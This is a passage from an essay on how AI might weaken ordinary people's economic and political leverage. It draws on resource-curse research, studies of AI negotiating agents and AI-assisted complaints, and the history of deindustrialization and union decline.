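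Their explanation is that governments didn't get most of the money until the 1970s. Before then, a handful of international companies controlled the wells, the shipping and the marketing, and kept most of the profit. Then nearly all oil-exporting developing countries nationalised the industry, and the revenue went to their rulers. This seems a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, partly because only four countries produced much oil as late as 1949, so most of the two centuries of data they studied could not show a curse. However, the explanation was worked out after the results were known, and several other things also changed around 1980.

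Oil companies prefer to invest in stable, well-governed places, and Ross notes that badly governed countries tend to explore and extract less. This is another reason to doubt that dictatorship simply leads to oil production, and it means that reverse causation should make the oil curse look smaller than it is.

As this history suggests, AI's effect would depend largely on who collects the money. At present AI revenue goes mostly to companies, as oil revenue did in the 1950s. A government with leading AI companies in its country could become a rentier by taxing or owning them. Most other governments have no such companies to tax. They may lose income tax as foreign AI replaces local workers, while still depending on whatever their citizens earn. They would be poorer, but would have less reason than a rentier government to ignore their people.

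### Why institutions that came first matter

Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, which is the usual explanation for how well it has done since. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, tested this explanation more generally on 42 countries where resource exports made up more than a tenth of GDP. They split the countries into two equal groups by the quality of their institutions and looked at growth from 1965 to 1990. Countries with more resources grew clearly more slowly in the group with worse institutions, but this relationship almost disappeared in the other group.

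Their model explains this with a choice that entrepreneurs face. They can run a productive business, or they can specialise in grabbing resource money through corruption and political connections. The quality of institutions is λ, the amount of resource money a producer gets for each unit that a grabber gets. At λ = 0 grabbers take it all, and at λ = 1 grabbing has no advantage. Everyone chooses to produce if λ is at least:

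resource income ÷ (resource income + total profits from production)

If resources bring in 100 and production would earn 300 in profit, a country needs a λ of at least 0.25 to do well. If resource income rises to 300, it needs at least 0.5. A country with λ = 0.4 would therefore do well in the first case and badly in the second, with the same institutions. Similarly, if AI leads to an economy in which a few companies earn much of the income, institutions that are good enough for today's economy might not be good enough for that one.

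*Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), a companion article by the same economists, adds that resource money may damage institutions, so countries that start with bad ones can suffer twice.

But competent officials and secure property can keep an economy growing without giving people much say. The group with better institutions included Gabon and Malaysia, both of which are among the oil-rich states that, in Ross's data, never became democratic between 1960 and 2008.

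### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most human labour would give governments and companies the incentives of a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. They call this the intelligence curse. Governments fund schools, roads and courts partly as an investment in future taxpayers, and that investment would no longer pay off if AI brought in the revenue instead.

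They use the example of teachers to answer the objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs. Parents may well still want human teachers, but parents without work can't pay for them, and a state that doesn't need educated workers has little reason to pay for them either. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

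Drago and Laine acknowledge that not all oil states behave this way. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and had each been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in states such as Oman provided generous welfare because they faced a threat of revolt, which is the same logic as in the franchise model. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat will work again, because a regime can return to repression once the danger passes and AI would make repression easier.

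The comparison with oil may understate the danger in some respects. An oil state still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and its oil will eventually run out, which gives it a reason to develop its people's skills. Advanced AI could replace the clerks and would keep improving.

In other ways, the comparison with oil probably overstates the danger. Oil brings in large profits because few countries have it and it is expensive to replace. AI prices have been falling very quickly, and open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so AI companies may not keep enough profit to support a whole state. But low prices don't remove the problem, because they also make it easier for every employer to do without people. A government could then lose its income tax revenue and have no rich AI company to tax instead.

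Another difference is that an oil exporter can sell to foreigners, so it doesn't need its own people as customers. If people everywhere lost their incomes, many companies would lose their customers. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another, without human consumers. That is possible in principle, but it would be very different from an economy like that of the United States, where consumers do most of the spending.

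The oil evidence also supports a narrower claim than theirs. It shows fairly well that rentier income helps dictators stay in power, but not that established democracies stop answering to their citizens once they receive it. People whose governments already ignore them have more to fear than people in democracies with strong institutions, who have some reason for hope.

Drago and Laine suggest the source of government revenue as a warning sign, which is sensible. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share that rich countries get from companies starts rising towards those levels, they will be much closer to having the incentives Drago and Laine describe.

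### How much do governments listen to poorer citizens now?

Votes protect people only as far as governments respond to what voters want. The best-known study of this, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 with the preferences of middle-income Americans and of affluent Americans, meaning those near the top tenth by income. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of adoption rose from about 18% to 45%. Once the study accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups, support among middle-income people made almost no difference.

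Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where the majorities disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Others have argued that when two groups' opinions are so closely correlated, the statistics can't reliably separate their influence. Gilens has answered that comparing bare majorities is a poor test, and that the affluent do much better when the groups' opinions are far apart.

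Middle-income Americans therefore probably have more influence than the original result suggested. The poor have less influence than the rich in either account. Branham and colleagues found that about 38% of proposals backed only by the rich or only by the middle became policy, compared with about 19% of those backed only by the poor.

Acemoglu and three colleagues found that democracies collect more tax than other regimes but have little or no effect on inequality, so the vote has achieved less than his own franchise model would predict. A second model of his offers a possible reason. In it, a small elite can spend money on lobbying, bribes or force. When citizens gain the vote, the elite spends just enough more to cancel their advantage, and it gets its way as often as before. The vote does shift power if democracy makes such spending less effective. The model also predicts that the elite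 wins more often when its spending buys more influence, so AI that made lobbying and persuasion cheaper for those who could afford the best systems would weaken the vote even if everyone kept the right to vote.

If poorer citizens get little from voting alone, more of their protection must come from employers and governments needing them. They would then lose more than the middle class if that need declined.

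### Do employers need people less yet?

The evidence so far on whether AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers ("No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", August 2026). The Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount ("Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring ("StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

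The French pattern matches what Drago and Laine predicted for the first stage of "pyramid replacement". They expected firms to start by hiring fewer beginners, which saves money without dismissing anyone, and to cut more senior jobs later. But the Canadian result is a reminder that firms also stop hiring beginners first in an ordinary slowdown. The evidence would be much stronger if experienced staff in exposed occupations were losing their jobs while similar people in other occupations kept theirs.

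Automation's effect on wages is separate from its effect on jobs. *Resolving the automation paradox* predicts that a lower labour share will raise pay. The average hourly wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per hour, so if automation cuts the share by 1% but raises output per hour by more than that, wages rise. For the United States, the paper estimates that a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for around 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The US equation fits loosely, explaining only 23% of the variation. The paper also assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because firms gain the power to charge more or pay less, workers lose without any gain in output to make up for it.

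The bargaining example can produce the same pattern. If the AI-using worker raised joint output to 140 while the employer's fallback stayed at 70, she would earn 45 instead of the original 40, but her share of output would fall from 40% to 32%. Since her fallback is unchanged, she can earn more only because the employer would lose more if she refused. Rising wages would therefore be evidence that employers still need their workers.

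They would be a weaker guide to the position of workers as a group. In the earlier example, the insurer's claims handlers got a raise just as their strikes lost most of their effect. When labour's share of income falls, more income also goes to profits, which a government can tax by collecting from a few large companies instead of millions of workers. Average pay could keep rising while governments came to depend on those companies for revenue.

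## What happens when one side of a dealing has better AI?

People can also lose out to an institution that still needs them. An insurer needs customers, but its AI may write a customer's policy, assess her claim and answer her objections. If she has a weaker AI, or none, she could do slightly worse in each dealing, even if neither side's alternatives to the deal have changed.

According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, so a small supplier may have to bargain with an agent before it has one of its own.

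### Markets with unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Afterwards, people brought in the real goods and swapped them.

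Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer.

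People rated the deals Opus and Haiku made for them as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also showed them the results of all four runs, without revealing which models had represented them, and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear, because a 17–11 split among so few people could be chance or a real preference for Opus. People were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone might reasonably care more about getting the right book than about saving two dollars.

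In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes between AI agents. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When a weaker model sold to a strong one, the price was 7–14% lower than when both sides had the strong model. When a weaker model bought from a strong one, it paid 1–2% more. A small change in price can cause a large change in profit. If a shop pays 80 for something it normally sells at 100, a 14% lower price cuts its profit from 20 to 6.

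The weaker models also broke their instructions more often. One small model agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for the strong model, and this happened mostly when the budget was low. These models are old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to today's agents.

Newer models still differ in how well they negotiate, but capability doesn't explain all of the difference. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. But a model's maker predicted how the two sides split the gains better than its capability did. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller when it faced the other companies' best models.

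How patient the agents were told to be mattered far more than either, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the split. This fits the importance of fallbacks, since someone who can wait can hold out for better terms. A user could tell her agent to act patient even if she needs the money this week, but a real opponent might not believe her. The experiment didn't test this, because Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was.

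Other kinds of instruction have had mixed effects. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices. MIT Sloan also reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their own agents' instructions, and the results varied more than when people bargained for themselves. So people who use the same model may still get unequal results, even if telling it to be tough doesn't help.

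### AI can help people complain

The best evidence that AI helps ordinary people against large companies comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes them on to banks and other financial firms. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1.1 million of these complaints. By March 2024, a detection program classed 9.8% as very likely AI-written. Firms gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3% of the complaints that were very likely AI-written and 39.9% of those that people had probably written unaided.

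People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used differences between postal areas in internet access and in how many residents speak another language at home, both of which help predict who uses AI. If these differences affect a firm's decision only through AI use, they can isolate AI's effect on the chance of relief, which the study estimated at 6.9 percentage points. Neither measure clearly predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption. People who would otherwise have had a worse chance of relief were more likely to use AI. In separate experiments, 1,010 participants judged complaints with the same facts, and clearer, more professional writing made relief more likely.

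Chatbots that help with complaints may benefit people with less education most. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) reports an average payout of $1,470 per successful complaint and finds that richer and better-educated people are more likely to ask for a refund, claim fraud and attach documents. A chatbot can remind someone to ask for a refund, but it can't supply a missing receipt.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by the third quarter of 2024, 19.9% of the text in such complaints came from AI in areas with fewer graduates, compared with 17.4% in areas with more. This is unusual for a new technology, which educated people tend to adopt first. As is usual with new technology, the share was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). These figures describe areas,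 so they can't show whether the AI users in a less-educated area were themselves less educated.

Good writing may impress a human complaint handler, but an AI handler might respond differently. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI rewrite complaints in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status, without changing the facts. Three AI systems then decided what each complainant should get. Styles meant to suggest older, better-educated and higher-status writers won money slightly more often, by at most half a percentage point. Changing the facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

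So if firms let AI decide complaints, people who write unaided may not lose much. But Priest compared AI-written texts only with each other, so the experiment doesn't directly test how a person's own rough draft would do. In the experiment, two versions of the same complaint also got different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to who the writer seemed to be. Having AI rewrite every complaint in one standard style nearly removed the gaps in one system, but it didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

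### Public comments and the problem of volume

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and the agency has to respond to the significant comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years. When a comment matched something an agency added to the final rule, the new text used the comment's wording 26% of the time.

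*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier findings that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. AI could help other people write the detailed comments that businesses pay lawyers for. But when Spangher and colleagues asked AI models how proposed rules should change, the answers were vaguer than people's comments, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed most with the government and least with labour unions, in some cases with only 26% of the unions' points. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't solve this. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot to comment on a safety rule should therefore tell it what he wants to say, since it may not raise his union's objections unprompted.

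AI can also help a campaign send many more comments. In June 2025, the air quality agency for much of Southern California was considering fees on gas heaters. It estimated that the fees would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 against this plan through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy tools. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and of the five who replied, three said they knew nothing about the messages. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate.

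Government Technology's headline, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, is stronger than the evidence in the article. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and three denials don't show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many residents worried about the cost. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, which is believable, but the emails may not have decided the vote.

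Even genuine comments become a problem when staff can't read them all. Suppose an agency's staff can closely read 1,000 comments, and 1,000 people write in unaided. If a campaign then adds 19,000 more and staff read a random 1,000 of the 20,000, each person who wrote unaided has only a 5% chance of being read. Staff can group nearly identical form letters and read one from each group, but this works less well when AI words every letter differently.

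At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse the comments. This can give every comment some attention, and a single unusual fact could still matter if the AI picks it out. But if an agency mainly wants a summary of common arguments, a campaign can make its argument look common.

People who write unaided might gain if agencies stop trusting written comments and give more weight to meetings and phone calls. About 250 people joined the California board's meeting online or in person, and a speaker is much harder to fake than an email. But this change would hurt shift workers who can't get time off, while industry groups can pay staff to attend. Checking who sent each comment would be fairer in principle, but most people may not reply when contacted, as the California agency found.

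### Who understands how the parts fit together?

People can hold an institution to account only if enough of them can tell when it is doing badly. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models how automation could change this for voters. At a port, for example, a customs officer understands inspections and a crane operator understands loading, while a few coordinators understand how inspections, ships and trains affect one another. A plan to expand the port involves all of these, so the coordinators are better placed to judge it.

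In the model, each worker can hold a fixed amount of knowledge, so someone who knows more fields knows less about each. People learn what their jobs require and use that knowledge when they vote. Two candidates compete by working to design good policies, and they work harder when voters are better at telling good policies from bad. Anyone in the model whose work AI takes over finds another job.

Suppose 20 of a port's 100 workers are coordinators and 80 are specialists. If AI takes over half the coordination, and the displaced workers spread across the remaining jobs, about 11 in 100 workers will be coordinators. If AI instead takes over the same amount of specialist work, about 22 in 100 will be. The port could produce just as much either way, but if AI took over the coordination, voters would understand complex policies less well and politicians would have less reason to get them right.

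Companies automate whatever saves the most labour, and nobody pays them for keeping voters knowledgeable. In the model, they may therefore automate coordination for a tiny saving even when automating specialist work would be better for society. Unequal understanding does further harm when a policy can favour some groups over others, because candidates direct more money to the groups that understand policy best. It can then be better to teach specialists about other fields, even if their jobs don't require it.

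The evidence for the model's first step is modest. Dutch workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their jobs gave them relevant knowledge, but Bonomi notes that this doesn't prove the jobs caused the greater accuracy. People also learn about policy from the news, school and unions, and they can now ask a chatbot. On the other hand, the model may be too optimistic in assuming that everyone finds new work, and people without jobs wouldn't learn about policy through work.

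The model is about voters and public policy, but something similar could happen inside an organisation. Some AI agents already direct other agents, which is a kind of coordination. If a hospital used such agents to schedule beds, staff and operating theatres, nurses would still know their own wards, but fewer people could explain why operations kept being cancelled. Inspectors, journalists and unions often depend on people who can explain such problems. Without those people, patients might have to rely on explanations from the hospital's own AI.

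### When is a cheap model good enough?

A cheap model may be enough when a decision depends on a fixed standard. If a bank wrongly charges a customer a fee, her AI needs to find the rule, state the facts clearly and ask for the money back. A better model would add little, and other customers' complaints don't weaken hers. But if the bank sets aside a fixed sum for refunds, customers compete for it, and a better model would give her an advantage.

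When applicants compete for one job, AI can help one only at another's expense, and if every cover letter is good, the employer has to choose in some other way. In a lawsuit, a cheap model may keep a litigant from missing a deadline or filing the wrong form, but that may not be enough if the other side's AI is better at finding the weak point in their case.

Haggling falls somewhere in between. The mid-range models in Liang and Xu's experiment almost never accepted a loss-making contract, so they protected well against the worst mistakes. They still got less against a stronger opponent. When the seller used GPT-5.2, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gains, while a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

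Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that the number of agents matters too. They expect a "good-enough" tier to cover most basic uses if the gains from better models taper off. But a company that can afford thousands of agents could still try many more approaches at once than a customer with one equally good agent.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent service, or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work in a second-hand market, where there are many possible buyers, but a tenant can't choose which AI her landlord uses.

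A cheap agent may protect people better by searching than by haggling. If it can compare twenty insurers overnight, its user has better alternatives and can turn down a bad deal even if the agent negotiates poorly. Searching helps much less when she has nowhere else to go, as with the only hospital in the area or a government office.

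## What did deindustrialization do to the influence of workers and regions?

Deindustrialization, the long decline of factory and mining work, weakened the bargaining power of workers in many regions of Europe and North America from the 1970s onwards. In towns built around one industry, almost everyone had few alternatives when that industry shrank. People in these regions kept their legal rights, including the vote, while the economy came to need their work less, so their experience is one of the closer historical tests of the gradual disempowerment argument.

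### How economists measured the China shock

Economists have studied the American losses to Chinese imports most closely. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by people's journeys to work. Nobody records which town loses a sale when a Chinese sofa arrives, so they estimated each zone's exposure from the industries it already had:

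Exposure per worker = sum over all industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ number of workers in the zone

Suppose furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion, and a zone with 50,000 workers has 10% of the country's furniture jobs. The method assigns it $100 million of those imports, or $2,000 per worker. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure in the median zone grew by $2,110 per worker, adjusted to a ten-year rate.

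Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture of every kind, which helps American factories and hides the damage from competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the part of import growth predicted by Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, such as Germany and Japan. If Chinese furniture was selling better in all of them, Chinese factories had probably improved. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that automation weakened the same industries in every rich country and let Chinese goods in, but China's own progress is the more plausible explanation because its manufacturing productivity was growing by about 8% a year.

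| Outcome in a commuting zone, 1990–2007 | Effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Number of manufacturing workers | −4.2% |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −0.77 percentage points |
| Same share, adults who never went to college | −1.11 percentage points |
| Same share, adults with at least some college | −0.42 percentage points |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.8% |
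| Yearly wage income per working-age adult | −$549 |
| Yearly government payments per resident | +$58 |

The fall in earnings came from outside manufacturing. Local services such as haircuts don't compete with Chinese imports, but when a factory closes, its former workers look for other local jobs and have less to spend in local shops. Shop assistants also have worse alternatives to their current jobs because the factory no longer hires. Average manufacturing wages did not clearly fall, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first and were no longer counted in the average.

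Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. About one in ten people who lost work went onto disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. The federal program for people who lose their jobs to trade paid an extra 23 cents per resident.

These comparisons show how much worse exposed zones did than other zones. Estimating total national job losses also requires assumptions about how losses in one place or industry affect others. MIT's *Q&A* with David Autor puts the total at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall by 2011.

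### Places recovered, but many workers didn't

China's share of the US market stopped rising quickly around 2010, so areas exposed to Chinese imports had most of a decade to adjust before the pandemic. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the damage remained in 2019. They estimated that import competition had cut the share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points since 2000. The overall employment rate fell by 86% of that amount, so other work had replaced few of the lost jobs. The losses were worse in areas with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries. In coal regions, employment rates were also still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

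*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study that followed individual workers through employment records, complicates this picture. By 2019, a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a measure of how much zones differ, had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4% of its working-age population in 2000, or about one manufacturing job in seven. But it had gained other jobs equal to 3.5% of that population, and all of the net gain came after 2010.

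Most of the new jobs were in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and most went to new workers. Many of these workers had been under 18 in 2000, and others were immigrants taking their first American job. The number of jobs recovered but the employment rate did not, because the population also grew. In 2019 that rate was still about one percentage point lower than in less exposed zones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

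Autor and colleagues conclude that the original factory workers did not recover on average, although their employment recovered more fully than their pay. By 2019, people who worked in manufacturing in an exposed zone in 2000 were nearly as likely to have a job as similar people elsewhere, but those who started with low or middling earnings were less likely to reach the top third of earners. They had also become less likely to take a job in another zone, although economists had expected workers to leave places that were losing jobs.

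Manufacturing employment shrank mainly because fewer young people, especially white men without degrees, entered it. The early signs from AI are similar, as employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners in some occupations exposed to it. Hiring cuts are hard to fight because the people who lose most never had the job and don't belong to its union.

### The miners' strikes of 1974 and 1984

Lower pay doesn't prove that workers lost leverage. The British coal miners are clearer evidence of lost leverage because they made much the same threat twice, ten years apart, and got opposite results.

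In November 1973, the National Union of Mineworkers banned overtime to win higher pay. Arab oil producers had just cut supplies, so oil was scarce and expensive, and Britain got most of its electricity from coal. To save power, the government limited most businesses to a three-day week from January. In February, 81% of the miners who voted backed a strike, and the Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed Britain. He lost office, and the new Labour government quickly gave the miners a large raise.

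In March 1984, the miners' union went on strike against pit closures. Britain still got most of its electricity from coal and needed it about as much as before, but this time the government had prepared to go without the strikers for much longer. The strike lasted almost a year, and the miners went back without an agreement.

In 1978, *The Economist* published a leaked Conservative report, written under Nicholas Ridley, on how to withstand a miners' strike. It recommended large coal stocks, plans for imports, power stations that could burn oil as well as coal, non-union lorry drivers and mobile police squads. Margaret Thatcher's government wasn't ready for a strike in 1981, so it backed down over pit closures and then built up coal stocks. The 1984 strike began in spring, when demand for electricity was falling. During the strike, power stations burned much more oil, and police from all over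 the country kept the roads to working pits open and made more than 11,000 arrests.

The miners were also divided. The union's leaders never held a national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working and formed a rival union in 1985. If the Nottinghamshire miners had joined the strike, coal stocks would have run down sooner, so the government's preparations alone don't explain the result.

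One small group did have leverage. The law required safety supervisors, called deputies, in every working pit, and in autumn 1984 their separate union voted to strike. A strike would have closed the Nottinghamshire pits as well. The government took the threat very seriously, and the deputies called off their strike in return for a new procedure for reviewing pit closures, which did little to prevent them.

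In the bargaining model, a coal stockpile improves the government's fallback for as long as the coal lasts. An AI system can do the same for an employer without running out, but only where AI can do the job. A hospital can't store up nursing care before a nurses' strike, and one legally required person can still stop work that is otherwise automated.

### Losing the organisation as well as the income

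British union membership fell from about 13 million in 1979 to roughly half that by the 2010s. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 16.8% of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 1983 and only 5.9% in 2024. Unions had been strong in mines and factories but were mostly weak in the shops and restaurants that were hiring. Canada also lost many factory jobs, yet about 30% of its employees are still in unions, so law and employers' opposition mattered too.

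The decline of unions also affected workers who had never joined one. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011), in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, estimated that it accounted for between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality from 1973 to 2007. Part of their explanation is that non-union employers used to pay more to keep unions out, and had less reason to as unions weakened.

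Unions also get their members to vote. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson, 2018) compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders to measure the effect of "right-to-work" laws, which let workers benefit from a union contract without paying the union. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Because the counties had similar economies, this comparison isolates the effect of weaker unions better than a study of factory closures could. So workers can lose some political influence even if they keep their jobs.

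A former steelworker who finds a job in a supermarket recovers some of his income, but not a union with offices, savings and experienced organisers. Rebuilding one takes years, and it is harder when his old colleagues work for twenty different employers.

### Votes in regions that lost factories

People in these regions could still vote, and imports seem to have changed how they voted. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared US congressional districts with different exposure to Chinese imports. Because districts often cut across commuting zones, the researchers divided the country into pieces that each lay in one county and one district, and gave each piece its commuting zone's exposure.

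Between 2002 and 2010, campaign donations from strongly liberal donors grew about 35% more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Donations from strongly conservative donors grew about 23% more, and donations from moderates showed no clear difference. The same gap in exposure between commuting zones raised Fox News's share of the cable news audience by about 5 percentage points.

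Exposed districts also became more likely to elect Republicans in every congressional election from 2010 to 2016. The effect on the party's total vote was small and in some years negative, but Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in safe ones. Mostly white areas moved towards conservative Republicans and mostly non-white areas towards liberal Democrats, and moderate Democrats lost in both. Autor and colleagues call their evidence of a realignment "strong though not definitive" and warn that dividing the data by race makes chance findings more likely.

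Britain's vote to leave the European Union followed a similar pattern. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) measured British regions' exposure to Chinese imports in the same way, using Chinese sales to the United States to isolate China's role. Support for Leave was about 2 percentage points higher in regions with one standard deviation more exposure. Leave won with 51.9%. Service workers reacted about as strongly as everyone else, although Chinese imports didn't threaten their jobs directly. Colantone and Stanig therefore think people voted on how their region was doing, regardless of their own situation.

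Colantone and Stanig first found no link between immigration to a region and its support for Leave. The journal version of their paper, *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), found one for immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU. *Not so far east* reproduced the original result on Chinese imports and found that imports from Central and Eastern Europe seemed to have had a larger effect. Trade probably increased support for Leave, but Chinese imports were only part of the reason.

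Robots may have had a similar effect in the United States. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found more support for Donald Trump in 2016 in labour markets more exposed to robots, after allowing for trade and offshoring. The researchers calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. But fewer than 80,000 votes decided those three states, so many other things could have changed the result. The calculation also assumes that both campaigns would otherwise have gone the same way.

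### Did winning attention bring the jobs back?

These regions had lost economic leverage, yet they helped decide some of the most important votes of the decade. This counts against the idea that explicit influence must fade once implicit influence does. Politicians courted Michigan because either party could win it, whether or not the national economy needed its factories.

The attention also changed policy. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that members of Congress from districts hit by imports became more likely to vote for protectionist bills. The effect appeared in both parties' safe seats and was about twice as large in competitive ones. The United States put tariffs on steel, aluminium and a large share of Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, and Britain left the EU in 2020.

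The tariffs did not restore the jobs. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson found that the tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the protected industries. Retaliation by other countries reduced employment, mostly in farming, and government subsidies offset only part of the damage. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce found that manufacturing industries more exposed to the tariffs lost jobs relative to others, because higher material costs and retaliation outweighed the protection. The research reviewed in *Places versus people* also offers little support for tariffs as a remedy for regional joblessness. These results concern the first round of tariffs. Manufacturing employment also fell in 2025 under much broader tariffs, but a single year's total can't show what would have happened without them.

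People in the regions that the tariffs protected still became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Perhaps they expected the jobs to come later, or valued a president who took their side. Either way, a politician could win their support with a policy that didn't improve their position at work. The regions had real influence over who governed and what the government tried, but much less over what employers did next, since a company that builds a factory protected by a tariff can still use robots instead of workers.

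### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Chinese imports hit particular towns while employers elsewhere kept hiring. Even the areas exposed to this competition eventually gained more jobs than they lost. Autor and colleagues tentatively suggest that public pensions and health insurance for retired factory workers helped pay for the new jobs in health care. Taxpayers in the rest of the country provided much of that money. If AI reduced the need for workers in many occupations and cities at once, there would be fewer growing industries to absorb people and fewer prosperous workers to tax.

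A broad shock could also give the people it harmed more political power. Factory towns needed close elections to get attention because they were a minority. If most working people were losing income and agreed on what to ask for, they could outvote everyone else. But they could do this only in their own country. A furniture worker in North Carolina can vote for the government that sets American tariffs, while a call-centre worker in Manila has no vote in the country whose AI replaces her.

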